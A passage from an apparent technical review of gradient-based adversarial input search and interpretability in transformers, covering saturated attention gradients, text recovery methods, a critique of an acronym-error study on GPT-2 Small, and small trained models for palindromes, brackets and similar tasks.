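A gradient can also be close to zero even when a swap would change the answer. Attention heads are an obvious example because they use a softmax to divide attention between positions. Suppose a head has two positions to attend to, and one scores 10 points higher. That position receives almost all the weight, and small changes in the scores hardly affect it, for the same reason that they hardly affect cross-entropy when a model is confident. Judging by the gradient, lowering the difference by 20 points would reduce the weight by only about 0.001,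 but it would actually move almost all the attention to the other position.

*AtP* (2024), another paper on attribution patching, reports that gradients approximate saturated attention poorly. It therefore recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the later computations. It also describes cases where large positive and negative effects cancel, making an important component appear to have no effect. A swap score sums effects over every path through the model, so the same cancellation could hide a useful swap.

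In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found flat regions of this kind in GPT-2 Small. They were also studying attribution, meaning how much each connection between components contributes to a task, and did not search for inputs. They examined one connection in a task where the model names the recipient of a gift, and compared its activation on an original sentence with its activation on an altered one. The gradient was almost zero at the original activation. A method that uses only this gradient would assign the connection little importance, even if replacing the activation has a large effect.

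Integrated gradients, an established remedy, averages the gradient at several points on a straight line between the two activations. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient was also close to zero along the first and last fifths of this line, and only the middle was informative. EAP-GP instead follows a path that depends on the model. At each step it moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the altered activation.

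They then used each method to choose a circuit containing 2.5% of the model's connections, and measured how much of the full model's performance it retained. On the recipient task, the score was 56.9% with the single gradient, 62.4% with the straight line and 80.1% with EAP-GP. On a task about which year could end a period, all three methods scored between 96.3% and 99.8%. So flat regions can badly distort the results for one task and hardly affect another in the same model. EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on the recipient task, and the single gradient took 12.6 seconds.

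This suggests that flat regions can hinder token searches. If both the current token and its best replacement lie in flat regions, the gradient at the current token provides little information about the replacement, and a search with a small learning rate leaves the region very slowly. A transformer that is almost perfect on one task may have heads that attend almost entirely to one position, which would make such regions common. Mixed embeddings may have an advantage here because the method of Guo and colleagues uses them to evaluate the model at points between tokens, where the gradient may be larger.

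### Interacting positions and local minima

Each swap score assumes that the rest of the string stays the same. In the string 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2, changing the second digit from 7 to 9 produces a palindrome, and so does changing the seventh from 9 to 7. An accurate classifier raises its "palindrome" logit after either swap, so both may score well in a search for a higher logit. But making both swaps gives 2 9 4 1 1 4 7 2, which has a mismatch in the same pair as before.

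Algorithm 1 can have this problem because it updates all the free positions at once, using gradients from a single string. In the second-order expansion, changing positions i and j together adds a cross term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, that neither swap's score includes. Zhang and Wang point out that joint patches have the same extra terms, and that the number of calculations needed to measure them all grows quadratically with the number of components.

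Sometimes two swaps help only in combination. Suppose a string has a loss of 1.2, and every single swap raises it. One swap raises it to 1.5 and another to 1.6, but the two together reduce it to zero. The string is a local minimum for a search that accepts only single swaps that lower the loss, so the search will never find this error from there, even if it calculates every loss exactly.

A beam search has a better chance because it keeps several strings, so it can keep one that looks worse for a step or two. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their beam search fooled the news classifier more often than a greedy search, which keeps only the best string. They found the largest difference for high-confidence errors.

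In another experiment, they trained a classifier on adversarial examples made quickly, by applying all the best-scoring character changes at once after one gradient calculation. The beam search, which recalculates the gradient after each change, still fooled this classifier on 69% of the texts, down from 98% without the training. They attribute much of the remaining vulnerability to the beam search being a stronger attack. Interactions between changes are plausibly part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the other differences between the two searches.

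Sampling from Θ has a related limitation because it chooses each position independently. If a classifier fails when two free digits are both 3 or both 5, but not on a mixture, giving 3 and 5 each a probability of one half at both positions produces a failing pair in only half the draws. Optimisation may settle on one pair, but the matrix cannot represent both without also including the mixtures.

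### Comparing searches on text recovery

Recent comparisons of discrete search methods use a different task, in which success is unambiguous. The researcher runs a language model on a known text and tries to recover the text from the vectors at one layer. The loss is the distance between these vectors and the ones a candidate text produces. In GPT-2, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a search can recover the text one token at a time.

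*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on 100 texts of 20 tokens each, using GPT-2 Small. The paper's own method, SipIt, uses the gradient to decide which tokens to try first and checks each one with an exact calculation. The second method is a version of SipIt that makes the same checks in random order. The third, HardPrompts, is the projected search of Wen and colleagues.

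| Method | Order of candidates | Tokens recovered | Mean time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardPrompts | Projection of a moving vector | 0% | 6,133 seconds |
| Random order | Random, with exact checks | 100% | 3,890 seconds |
| SipIt | Gradient-guided, with exact checks | 100% | 28 seconds |

The two methods with exact checks differ only in the order they try tokens, so the gradient made the search about 140 times faster. HardPrompts' failure is harder to interpret, because it was built to find any of the many prompts that have a given effect, whereas recovery accepts only one answer. HardPrompts also does not confirm each token before moving on to the next.

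Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a search that moves a vector freely and looks for real tokens only at the end. Once the vector for a position stops moving, their method lists the nearest tokens and tests them in order of distance until one reproduces the stored vector. If none does, it returns the nearest token. With 1,000 optimisation steps and a list of 2,000 tokens, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts without error. With 2,000 steps and a list of 10,000, it recovered 97.5%.

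They attribute this improvement to the longer list, but the number of steps had also doubled. In separate runs with the list fixed at 2,000 tokens, the recovery rate reached 84% at 2,000 steps. The sets of texts were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the extra steps and the longer list each account for a good part of the gain.

Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. According to Słowikowski and Majewski, these tokens have many close neighbours in GPT-2's embedding table, so a vector that is slightly off projects to the wrong token. Some vectors converged to a low loss, but their nearest token was still wrong. Digits caused fewer errors in GPT-2, but a palindrome classifier learns its own embeddings, so the user should check how far apart they are.

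SipIt recovered all 100 texts in a shared test set, at 0.65 seconds per token. The method of Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 96% of them with its most thorough settings, at 30.6 seconds per token. They explain that SipIt projects to a real token at every optimisation step, tests it, and then excludes it. This exclusion stops the projection from returning to the same token, and it would be easy to add to Algorithm 1. With several free positions, the search should exclude whole strings it has already tested, because a digit that was harmless in one string may cause an error in another.

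These success rates are unlikely to carry over to searches for errors. In text recovery, every position has one correct token, and an exact check confirms it immediately. In a search for a misclassified palindrome, there is no such check for individual digits, and there may be no error to find.

Exact re-evaluation corrects the shortlist's ranking, but it cannot recover a token that the gradient ranked too low to include. In a model with ten digits, the user can avoid this by testing all ten at each free position. Testing one swap at a time still misses swaps that help only in combination, and a beam search or a new starting string is more useful for those.

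Restarts help when success depends on where the search begins. If each start independently has a 5% chance of leading to an error, 50 starts have a 92% chance of finding at least one. They don't help if the mask excludes every failing string, or if the gradient is almost zero at all the starting strings. Słowikowski and Majewski used a fixed random seed, so their results don't show how many of their failures a second start would have fixed. It makes sense to include some starting strings with a small logit difference, since the model is closer to a mistake there and its outputs may be less saturated.

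## A full case: three-letter acronyms in GPT-2 Small

García-Carrasco and colleagues demonstrated Algorithm 1 with GPT-2 Small on the task of completing three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O". The rule is as clear as the one for palindromes, because the correct answer is always the first letter of the third abbreviated word.

They wanted to know which letters GPT-2 tends to get wrong and which attention heads are responsible. They concluded that the model is especially error-prone when the third word begins with A or S, and that head 10.10 contributes most to these errors by making the model more likely to predict Q. The search did find inputs that cause errors, but the evidence for both conclusions has gaps that some fairly small experiments could fill.

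### The prompts and the circuit

García-Carrasco and colleagues built the prompts from a public list of 91,000 nouns, keeping only combinations in which GPT-2's tokeniser treats each word, and each letter of the acronym, as a single token. One prompt is "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ", for which the correct answer is A.

To find the relevant heads, they replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output when the prompt had a different third word. Of GPT-2's 144 heads, the logit difference dropped most when they replaced the outputs of 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

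In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) had already described a larger circuit that includes the same three heads. For that study, they used 800 acronyms and examined all three letters. GPT-2 did well, with an average logit difference of 2.22. They separately changed the current word, the earlier words and the letters already in the acronym, which helped them trace different kinds of information. They identified eight heads in the circuit.

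| Heads | Role in the circuit study | Among the three main heads in the adversarial study |
|---|---|---|
| 8.11, 10.10 | Copy the current word's capital letter, and carry information about the previous one | Yes |
| 9.9 | Copies the current word's capital letter | Yes |
| 11.4 | Copies the current word's capital letter | No |
| 5.8 | Carries information about the previous capital letter | No |
| 1.0, 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information from each word to the next | No |

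The researchers call the four copying heads "letter movers". To check the circuit, they replaced the output of every head in the model with its average over the dataset, then restored the circuit's eight heads one by one. For the third letter, restoring head 8.11 alone raised the logit difference from about −1 to about 2. With all eight restored, the model did at least as well as the complete GPT-2.

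The adversarial study changed only the third word when patching, so it could not show which heads carry information about earlier words. Its results therefore leave out part of what head 10.10 does, which matters when the head pushes towards an unexpected letter.

The two studies also divide words into tokens differently. In the circuit study every word had two tokens, such as "C" and "ane", so the letter to copy was its own token. García-Carrasco and colleagues passed the embeddings of such capital letters through the letter movers' OV matrices and found that the heads together map a capital at the start of a word to the same capital in an acronym. In the adversarial study each noun is one token, so the model has to extract the first letter, A, from the embedding of "Amp". Earlier layers, including their MLPs, may do some of this. The circuit study found that MLPs were not relevant, but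 it tested only words whose first letter was already a token. The adversarial study reports patching results for heads alone, so an error could begin in an MLP and reach the output through a head that copies correctly.

### A search over one word

For the adversarial search, García-Carrasco and colleagues set the mask so that only the third word could change. They also limited the embedding table to the one-token nouns in their dataset, so projection always produced a noun. They ran the search in batches of 128 until they had 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 got wrong.

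A new third word often changes the correct letter, but the paper does not describe updating that letter during the search. Its later analysis groups the prompts by the first letter of the new word, so the new letter must have been determined at some point, perhaps only after the search. The paper links to its code and supplementary material, where readers can look for this step.

Changing the third word can also change how the tokeniser divides the acronym. GPT-2's tokeniser joins common strings into single tokens, and the circuit study found that only 2,740 of the 17,576 possible three-letter acronyms split into three single-letter tokens. The acronyms in the adversarial study's starting prompts all split this way, but those in the prompts its search produced may not have.

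Suppose the search changes "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" to "The Slam Quick Lake (SQ". The correct letter is now L, and the full acronym is SQL, a common database language. If the tokeniser stores SQL as one token, S, Q and L will rarely have appeared as separate tokens in succession in GPT-2's training data. The model might then give L a low logit for a reason unrelated to copying the first letter of "Lake". The paper does not mention a check for this, though one could easily tokenise every completed acronym and discard those that do not split into three single-letter tokens.

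### Over-represented letters

García-Carrasco and colleagues next compared the third letters in the adversarial prompts with those in the original dataset. For each letter i they calculated

Δpᵢ = (pᵢ,adv − pᵢ,orig) / pᵢ,orig,

where pᵢ,adv is the letter's share of the adversarial prompts and pᵢ,orig is its share of the original ones. A value of −1 means that the letter has disappeared, 0 means that its share is unchanged, and 1 means that its share has doubled.

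They write that A and S are "6 and 3 times more likely" to appear among the adversarial prompts. These numbers are probably values of Δp, since their chart has an axis that runs from −1 to 6. If so, A's share was seven times its original share, and S's was four times. For example, if A began 4% of the original third words, it began 28% of the adversarial ones.

They take the result to mean that GPT-2 is much more likely to make errors on A and S. This would follow if they had drawn prompts at random and kept the ones that the model got wrong. Let eᵢ be the error rate for letter i and ē the overall error rate. The letter's share of the errors would then be pᵢ,orig eᵢ / ē, which gives

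Δpᵢ = eᵢ/ē − 1.

A value of 6 for A would mean that GPT-2 makes errors on A-words at seven times its overall rate.

But a gradient search does not choose words at random. Let rᵢ be the share of runs that end on a word beginning with letter i, let e′ᵢ be the error rate among those runs, and let ē′ be the error rate among all runs. Then

1 + Δpᵢ = (rᵢ / pᵢ,orig) × (e′ᵢ / ē′).

The first factor describes where the search goes, and the second describes how often the model fails there. If 4% of the nouns begin with A but 28% of runs end on an A-word, Δp is 6 even when the error rate is the same for every letter.

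The search could favour certain words because of where their embeddings lie. A moving vector may project more often to a noun whose embedding is close to many others. This is plausible because, in Słowikowski and Majewski's results on text recovery, crowded regions of the embedding table often led to the wrong token.

A few nouns might also account for most of the effect. If the search repeatedly finds the same A-noun, that noun can appear in hundreds of adversarial prompts even if GPT-2 handles other A-nouns well. The weakness would then involve that particular word, not the letter A. The paper does not give counts for individual nouns.

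The excess of A and S is still some evidence about the model, because the search moves towards words that are estimated to lower the loss. However, measuring how much more often GPT-2 fails on those letters requires the error rate for each letter on prompts that the search did not select, rather than the size of the excess.

### Testing every noun

García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that gradient search is better than brute force because the number of possible replacements grows exponentially with the length of the sample. With V candidate words and k free positions, there are Vᵏ combinations. In their experiment k is 1, so brute force needs only one forward pass per noun to find the exact answer for a prompt.

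If there are 2,000 candidate nouns, testing each with 128 different pairs of opening words takes 256,000 forward passes on prompts of fewer than ten tokens. The original experiments ran on a laptop graphics card with 6 GB of memory, and a card like that could probably finish this in minutes.

A single gradient run may take less compute than testing the full list. A run of 100 steps takes as much compute as 300 forward passes if a backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, while the full list takes 2,000 forward passes. But the gradient run returns at most one final prompt and may miss an error. Testing the full list finds every noun that causes an error with those two opening words, and shows how close the model comes to failing on the rest.

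The full list would also give the missing error rates for letters and individual nouns. If GPT-2 fails on 10% of prompts with A-words and 9% of prompts with other words, a sevenfold excess of A in the adversarial set comes mostly from the search. If the rates are 35% and 3%, A really is a weakness. The researcher could also compare the search's 1,000 errors with the full list to see which errors the search tends to miss.

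Random sampling might have been enough to collect the errors. If GPT-2 gets one prompt in twenty wrong, 20,000 random prompts will contain about 1,000 errors. The main text gives no overall error rate for the one-token nouns, so we can't tell how rare these failures are.

Enumeration becomes much less practical when more words can vary. With 2,000 candidates for each of the three words, there are eight billion prompts. A gradient search could be very useful at that scale, but the acronym experiment does not test it there.

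### Head 10.10 and the letter Q

To explain the errors on A, García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated each head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 all contributed negatively on the adversarial prompts, 10.10 considerably more than the other two. They then calculated how strongly 10.10's output pointed towards each capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q over A. The prompts with S gave similar results, including a push towards Q.

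The logit difference is negative on every prompt the model gets wrong, so some of the contributions that add up to it must be negative too. A head that normally helps can stand out among these simply because its contribution varies more than those of other heads.

This effect is easy to calculate if the contributions are independent and follow normal distributions. Let head i have an average contribution μᵢ and variance σᵢ². On prompts where the total is t, its expected contribution is

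μᵢ + (σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ²) × (t − Σⱼμⱼ).

Suppose three heads contribute 2, 1 and 1 on average, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. Their average total is 4. On errors where the total is −2, the contributions have fallen by 6, and the first head accounts for 4 of that, so the expected contributions are −2, 0 and 0. The first head appears to cause the error, although it is normally the most helpful of the three and has no special defect.

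Head 10.10 repeatedly favours the same wrong letter, Q, which random variation would not explain, so the Q result is better evidence of a specific mechanism. But the result appears for both A and S, which suggests that the cause may have little to do with either letter.

The head might push towards Q on nearly all prompts, including those that GPT-2 gets right. The push may then contribute to an error when the other heads only weakly support the correct letter, but it would not explain why A-words or S-words are difficult. The researcher can check this by calculating the same letter scores for correctly answered prompts with A, S and several other letters. The paper does not report this comparison.

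The Q could also come from another part of the prompt. "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" contains a Q in "Quick" and another in the acronym. The circuit study found that head 10.10 carries information about the previous capital letter and gives considerable attention to the last token of the previous word. In the adversarial study the previous word is a single token, so the head may sometimes copy that word's initial.

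Nouns beginning with Q are rare, so this explanation requires prompts with Q to be more common among the 1,000 errors than in the original dataset. That could happen if they are easier to turn into errors. The search doesn't change the first two words, but keeping only successful runs still favours some opening words over others. Comparing adversarial prompts with and without Q in the opening words would show whether the push depends on Q. The earlier study by García-Carrasco and colleagues can't answer this because it excluded acronyms containing Q, X or U.

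A third possibility is that 10.10 misreads certain nouns because the model represents different letters in overlapping directions. One can check for this by passing the model's internal vector for "Amp" directly through the head's OV matrix, which removes the rest of the prompt's influence on attention. If the result favours Q for many A-nouns and S-nouns, but not for others, the head probably misreads those words. The vector should come from the layer just before the head, since earlier layers may have changed the information about the first letter.

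It is also unclear how often GPT-2 answered Q, because the paper reports which letter 10.10 favours but not which letter the complete model chose. In the paper's charts, the colour scale for the heads' contributions to the logit difference runs from −0.4 to 0.4, while the scale for 10.10's push towards individual letters runs from about −20 to 40. If Q were usually the highest-scoring wrong letter and both charts used the same units, 10.10's contribution should be far below −0.4.

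A simple explanation may be that the colour scale cuts off larger values, or that the second calculation omits the final layer normalisation, which rescales the output. But the best wrong letter may often have been something other than Q. Counting the model's actual answers would resolve this.

### Changing the head's output

Attribution alone cannot show that head 10.10 causes the errors. To test this, a researcher has to change the head's output on the failing prompts and see whether GPT-2 then gets them right. García-Carrasco and colleagues used patching to locate the circuit on ordinary prompts, but they report only attribution for the adversarial prompts.

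A suitable test would change only the third word and keep its first letter. If GPT-2 fails on "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" but succeeds when the third word is "Arm", the researcher could insert head 10.10's output from the second prompt into a run on the first. If this often corrects the answer, while the same replacement for 8.11 or 9.9 does not, that is good evidence that 10.10 matters to the failure. Repeating the experiment with outputs from other failing A-prompts would help rule out the possibility that any replacement changes the answer.

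The researcher could test the role of Q more narrowly by removing only the part of 10.10's output that favours Q over the correct letter. They should also test this change on prompts that GPT-2 already gets right, since it might cause new errors, especially on words that begin with Q.

Direct contributions may predict these effects poorly because later components can react to the change. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well estimates of internal effects predict the results of interventions, includes the task where GPT-2 names the recipient of a gift. Its account of the known circuit lists 9.9 among the primary heads that copy the correct name, and 10.10 among the backup heads. It defines the effect of disabling a set of heads m on prompt i as

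Yᵢ(m) = LDᵢ,clean − LDᵢ,ablate(m),

where LD is the logit difference. A positive value means that the heads were helping, and a negative value means that they were making the answer worse.

Suppose that an acronym prompt has a logit difference of −0.6, and 10.10 contributes −1.5 directly. Subtracting this contribution suggests that the difference would be +0.9 without the head. But if a head in layer 11 responds by contributing 1.2 less towards the correct letter, the actual difference is −0.3, and GPT-2 is still wrong. The measured effect of 10.10 is then −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3, only a fifth of its direct contribution. The experiment would show whether the backup behaviour from the names task also occurs with acronyms, so there is no need to assume it.

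### Later work on the acronym task

García-Carrasco and colleagues proposed extending the search to words with several tokens. Algorithm 1 changes each token separately, so it could join the beginning of one word to the end of another and produce a meaningless string. To avoid this, they suggested adding terms for fluency and meaning, like those of Guo and colleagues. They also proposed developing ways to reduce the effects of the vulnerabilities the search finds.

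Their next paper, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), turned to making GPT-2 smaller, with predicting the third letter of acronyms as one of its three tasks. The method goes through the model's components from the last layer to the first and permanently removes each one that barely affects the predictions on a sample of prompts. It removed up to 82.77% of the parameters in their experiments. The publications section of García-Carrasco's website lists no other paper after the adversarial study.

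A researcher could also run the failing prompts through the pruned model and check whether head 10.10 still pushes towards Q. If it does, there are fewer components to investigate. If the error disappears, the removed components may have contributed to it, though pruning can also change how the remaining heads behave.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce human explanations of six published circuits, including the eight-head acronym circuit. They gave the agent each circuit's components and had it design experiments to work out what each one does. They judged its explanations against the published descriptions, but found that some of these descriptions were incomplete or open to dispute.

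For example, researchers had labelled a head in another language model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. "Letter mover" may be a similarly incomplete description of 10.10 if the head copies the right letter on most prompts but favours Q on others. The agent started with 20 prompts for each task, so it could easily miss such behaviour if neither those prompts nor any it wrote itself triggered the error.

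## Models trained on one task: palindromes, brackets, unique characters and regression

Errors are easier to trace in a transformer trained on a single task than in GPT-2, and researchers have worked out how several single-task models compute their answers. The known failures of these models have different causes. Gradient attacks are best documented for the regression models.

| Model | Layers and heads per layer | Accuracy | Origin of the known failures |
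|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome classifier | 2 layers, 2 heads | Wrong on certain sets of strings | Ordinary training |
| First unique character | 2 layers, 3 heads | About 99% | Ordinary training, with known weaknesses left in |
| Bracket classifier | 3 layers, 2 heads | 99.99% on random strings | Strings that had fooled other models |
| Copying with hidden patterns | 4 layers, 4 heads | Over 98% on each hidden pattern | Deliberate training design |
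| In-context regression | 2 to 16 layers, 8 heads | Numerical answers, measured by squared error | Gradient search |

### The palindrome classifier

Callum McDougall trained the palindrome classifier for ARENA, a programme that teaches interpretability research. It was the July 2023 puzzle in a monthly series. He later published an explanation of how it works, which Acelas advised participants in the repair puzzle not to read because it makes the repair considerably easier.

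In the repair puzzle, participants rebuild head 0.1, a first-layer head. If the right weights for this head give perfect accuracy, then the model can classify every failing string correctly without changes to its embeddings or other three heads. Head 0.1 may still not have caused the original errors, since a well-chosen head can also compensate for a weakness elsewhere.

The number of layers probably doesn't cause the errors either. A two-layer transformer with hand-set weights and only 11-dimensional embeddings can recognise palindromes exactly. That construction differs from McDougall's model in some details, including a hard threshold at the output, but it suggests that the errors come from the solution that training happened to find.

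A simple two-layer design shows how a good classifier can fail on particular sets of strings, though McDougall's model may work differently. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror position and subtracts that digit's embedding from its own, giving e(a) − e(b), which is zero when the digits match. In the second layer, END scores each position by the dot product of this difference with a fixed vector q. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the scores.

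Suppose that a string of twenty digits has one mismatched pair. One of its positions has the score g = q · e(a) − q · e(b), its mirror has −g, and the other 18 positions have zero. The head writes

g(e^g − e^(−g)) / (18 + e^g + e^(−g)).

This is 1.58 for g = 3, 0.11 for g = 1 and 0.026 for g = 0.5. If the classifier rejects a string when the output exceeds 0.05, it will accept every string whose only mismatch is between two digits with g = 0.5. Two such mismatches give 0.051, just enough for a rejection. Random strings almost never have so few mismatches, so random testing would miss the problem. A gradient search would suit this design because the output falls smoothly as the two digits' scores move closer together.

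### The first unique character

McDougall's puzzle for August 2023 used a model that outputs, at each position in a string, the first character that has appeared exactly once so far. For the string a b a c b, the correct answers are a, a, b, b and c, because the answer changes to b when a repeats and to c when b repeats.

The model has no MLPs, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. McDougall trained it on all positions at once and kept the version with the highest accuracy over 50 passes through the data.

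The model adds up evidence from several routes through its heads, whereas an exact algorithm would discard every repeated character and choose the earliest one left. Some routes suppress repeated characters. A first-layer head attends from a repeated character back to its first occurrence, and second-layer heads use this information to attend to the repeated character and lower its logit. Other routes favour characters that appear early and differ from the current one. Both properties are more common among correct answers, but neither guarantees that a character is unique.

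The second-layer heads also divide the alphabet. Head 1.0 handles a and c, head 1.1 handles d, e, f and j, and head 1.2 handles b, g, h and i. Nothing in the task favours this division, and a more even one might work better. Error rates could therefore vary between characters because of how training assigned characters to heads.

McDougall knew the model had weaknesses that might allow adversarial examples, and he left them in. He invited participants to construct such examples from their understanding of the mechanism, so this was a search by hand.

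The string a b c a b c d is a plausible adversarial input. At the last position the answer is d, because a, b and c have each appeared twice. But d is also the latest character and the current one, so the routes that favour early characters unlike the current one give it little support. The model has to rely mainly on suppressing a, b and c. Running the string would show whether this is enough.

At 99% accuracy, a tester can collect errors without gradients, because a random sample of 100,000 predictions would contain about 1,000 of them. The same sample would also give an error rate for each character without the selection problem in the acronym study, where the search may have favoured certain words.

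### The bracket classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a transformer to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The string (()) is balanced, but )( is not, because its last bracket is never closed. The model has an MLP in each layer, and every position can attend to every other. It classifies the string at a BEGIN marker before the first bracket.

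Redwood's explanation uses the proportion pᵢ of opening brackets from position i to the end of the string. A string is balanced if it meets two conditions:

- p₁ = 0.5, so the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position, so no opening bracket lacks a later closing one.

In)( the first condition holds, but the last bracket on its own gives p₄ = 1.

According to the explanation, the model computes the answer in four steps:

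1. Head 0.0 attends from each position roughly equally to that position and all later ones. It writes in nearly opposite directions for opening and closing brackets, so its output is approximately (2pᵢ − 1)u for a fixed vector u.
2. The MLPs in the first two layers convert this into signals for whether each condition holds.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count check from the first bracket to BEGIN. They also check that the first bracket is an opening one.
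4. Head 2.1 looks for positions where pᵢ exceeds 0.5 and writes evidence against balance at BEGIN.

Causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that an explanation treats as equivalent, supported these main claims better than a more detailed version.

The checks partly overlap. Head 2.0 recognises about half of the unbalanced strings that pass the count check but violate the second condition. Head 2.1 misses some strings that fail both, many of which end in an opening bracket but contain far more closing brackets than opening ones.

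The cause seems to be that head 0.0 also attends somewhat to earlier brackets. If it gives a share b of its attention to the brackets before a position, the proportion that it effectively measures there is

p_adj = b × p_before + (1 − b) × p_after,

where p_after includes the bracket at the position itself. Take the string)))( and suppose that b = 0.7 at the last position. One of the five earlier brackets is an opening one, so the effective proportion is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. This is below 0.5, and head 2.1 can miss the violation. But the string has two opening brackets and four closing ones, so the count check catches it.

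Redwood proved that, if this account of the attention is right, the imprecision never changes the final answer. The overall proportion p₁ is also a weighted average of p_before and p_after, but it gives more weight to the earlier brackets than p_adj does. If p₁ is 0.5, p_adj therefore exceeds 0.5 only when p_after does. This means p_adj and p_after give the same result for strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the count check rejects all other strings.

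This proof assumes that the count check works perfectly. An adversarial string has to get past both checks, so the most promising candidates are strings with almost equal counts.

### One wrong bracket at length 10 and length 40

Changing one bracket in a string of length n with equal counts leaves n/2 + 1 brackets of one type. If the extra bracket is an opening one, the proportion becomes

p₁ = (n/2 + 1)/n = 0.5 + 1/n.

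This is 0.6 at length 10 and 0.525 at length 40. In the approximate formula for head 0.0, the output at the first bracket falls from 0.2u to 0.05u between those lengths. A cut-off between balanced and unbalanced strings could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6 at length 10, but only from 0.5 to 0.525 at length 40.

The position of the extra bracket also matters. If it comes last, the proportion at that position is 1 for any length, and head 2.1 has a strong signal. If all the opening brackets come before all the closing ones, the signal is weak at every position.

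| String | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 opening, then 4 closing | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| 21 opening, then 19 closing | 0.525 | 0.513 | 0.500 |

The opposite imbalance may be even harder for the model. A string of 19 opening brackets followed by 21 closing ones has p₁ = 0.475. Only the equal-count check can reject it, because the string begins with an opening bracket and the proportion never exceeds 0.5.

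Under this mechanism, the logit difference should shrink with length when the count is wrong by one bracket, and errors should be most common among long strings of this kind. Redwood's published experiments do not test this, because they use only randomly generated strings and do not report errors by length.

The model's high accuracy limits how serious the weakness can be. About 1% of uniformly random strings of length 40 begin with an opening bracket, contain 19 opening and 21 closing brackets, and satisfy the second condition throughout. A model that regularly failed on these could hardly reach 99.99% accuracy on random data, unless strings of this length were rare in that data.

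The prediction could also be wrong because the model can take length into account. Head 0.0's attention at an opening bracket depends on the bracket's position and the length of the string, so the MLPs might learn a stricter cut-off for long strings. They might also respond so steeply near 0.5 that a difference of only 0.025 clearly changes their output.

Errors on long strings could also arise because Redwood's model saw too few of them in training, though it did see some of length 40. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained transformers on simple string edits and found that they often handled strings shorter than those in training but had great difficulty with longer ones. The length of segments within the string could matter just as much.

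A tester can distinguish these explanations by keeping the length at 40 and increasing the imbalance, moving from 19 opening brackets to 18 and then 17. If errors disappear as the imbalance grows, the weak signal is probably the cause. If they remain equally common, length is a better explanation.

Odd lengths bring the proportion even closer to 0.5, for example to about 0.513 with 20 opening brackets out of 39. But no string of odd length can be balanced, and the training data included odd lengths as a special case, so the model may recognise these strings without counting precisely.

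### The adversarial strings in the bracket training data

About 92% of the bracket classifier's training data was random strings of even length. Balanced strings rarely occur by chance, so Redwood added more until they made up about 26% of that set. The rest of the training data was special cases, such as empty strings and odd lengths, and "tricky" strings that had fooled other models.

The classifier still struggles on the adversarial strings, although it trained on examples of them. This is partly why Redwood excluded them from its analysis. The 99.99% accuracy applies only to the random strings, and Redwood published no accuracy for the adversarial ones.

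These strings could be an easy test of the 1/n prediction. If the model's failures are mostly long strings with a count off by one bracket, they fit the mechanism, but if many have a large imbalance or clearly violate the second condition, the explanation is incomplete. Some failures apparently transfer from one bracket model to another, which can also be evidence about mechanisms.

Language models make mistakes with brackets too. *Failure by Interference* studies models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and finds that many heads and neurons promote answers independently. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, while others often promote the wrong token. An error occurs when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. The paper also introduces RASteer, which improves performance by increasing the contribution of the reliable components.

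Redwood's classifier usually avoids this problem on random strings. When one head detects a fault and another doesn't, the evidence of the fault normally outweighs the other head's contribution. A gradient search would lower the loss by weakening that evidence, and could do so without finding a string on which both heads fail. Comparing the heads' contributions before and after the search would show which ones changed.

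### Failures built into the training data

Acelas trained two other puzzle models to behave differently on part of their inputs. One is the copying model with five hidden patterns. It takes twelve numbers and outputs six of them, normally by copying every other position. When the input matches a hidden pattern, the model copies different positions. A pattern might be that all twelve numbers are multiples of 3. If even one number breaks the pattern, the model copies every other position as usual.

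This makes the model useful for testing a search method, because its maker knows exactly which inputs trigger the unusual behaviour. The model may also be hard to search with gradients. An input with eleven multiples of 3 gives the same answer as an input with none, so changing one number at a time shows no progress until the last change. The search can succeed only if the logits start to change before the pattern is complete.

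The second model has three layers with four heads each. On inputs of nine tokens, it adds binary numbers of one or two digits. Acelas trained it to do a different but related task on inputs of 24 tokens, and it answers more than 99.9% of inputs correctly across both lengths. Participants may run the model only on the short inputs and must predict what it does on the long ones. A gradient search over nine positions cannot find the second task, because the model does it only on longer inputs.

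In both cases, the outputs are errors if the rule is to copy every other position or to add, but they match the labels that Acelas used in training. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series inspired by McDougall's, has other small models, including one that finds the largest number in a list. These models would also be suitable for adversarial search because their tasks have clear rules.

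### Changing the examples in a regression prompt

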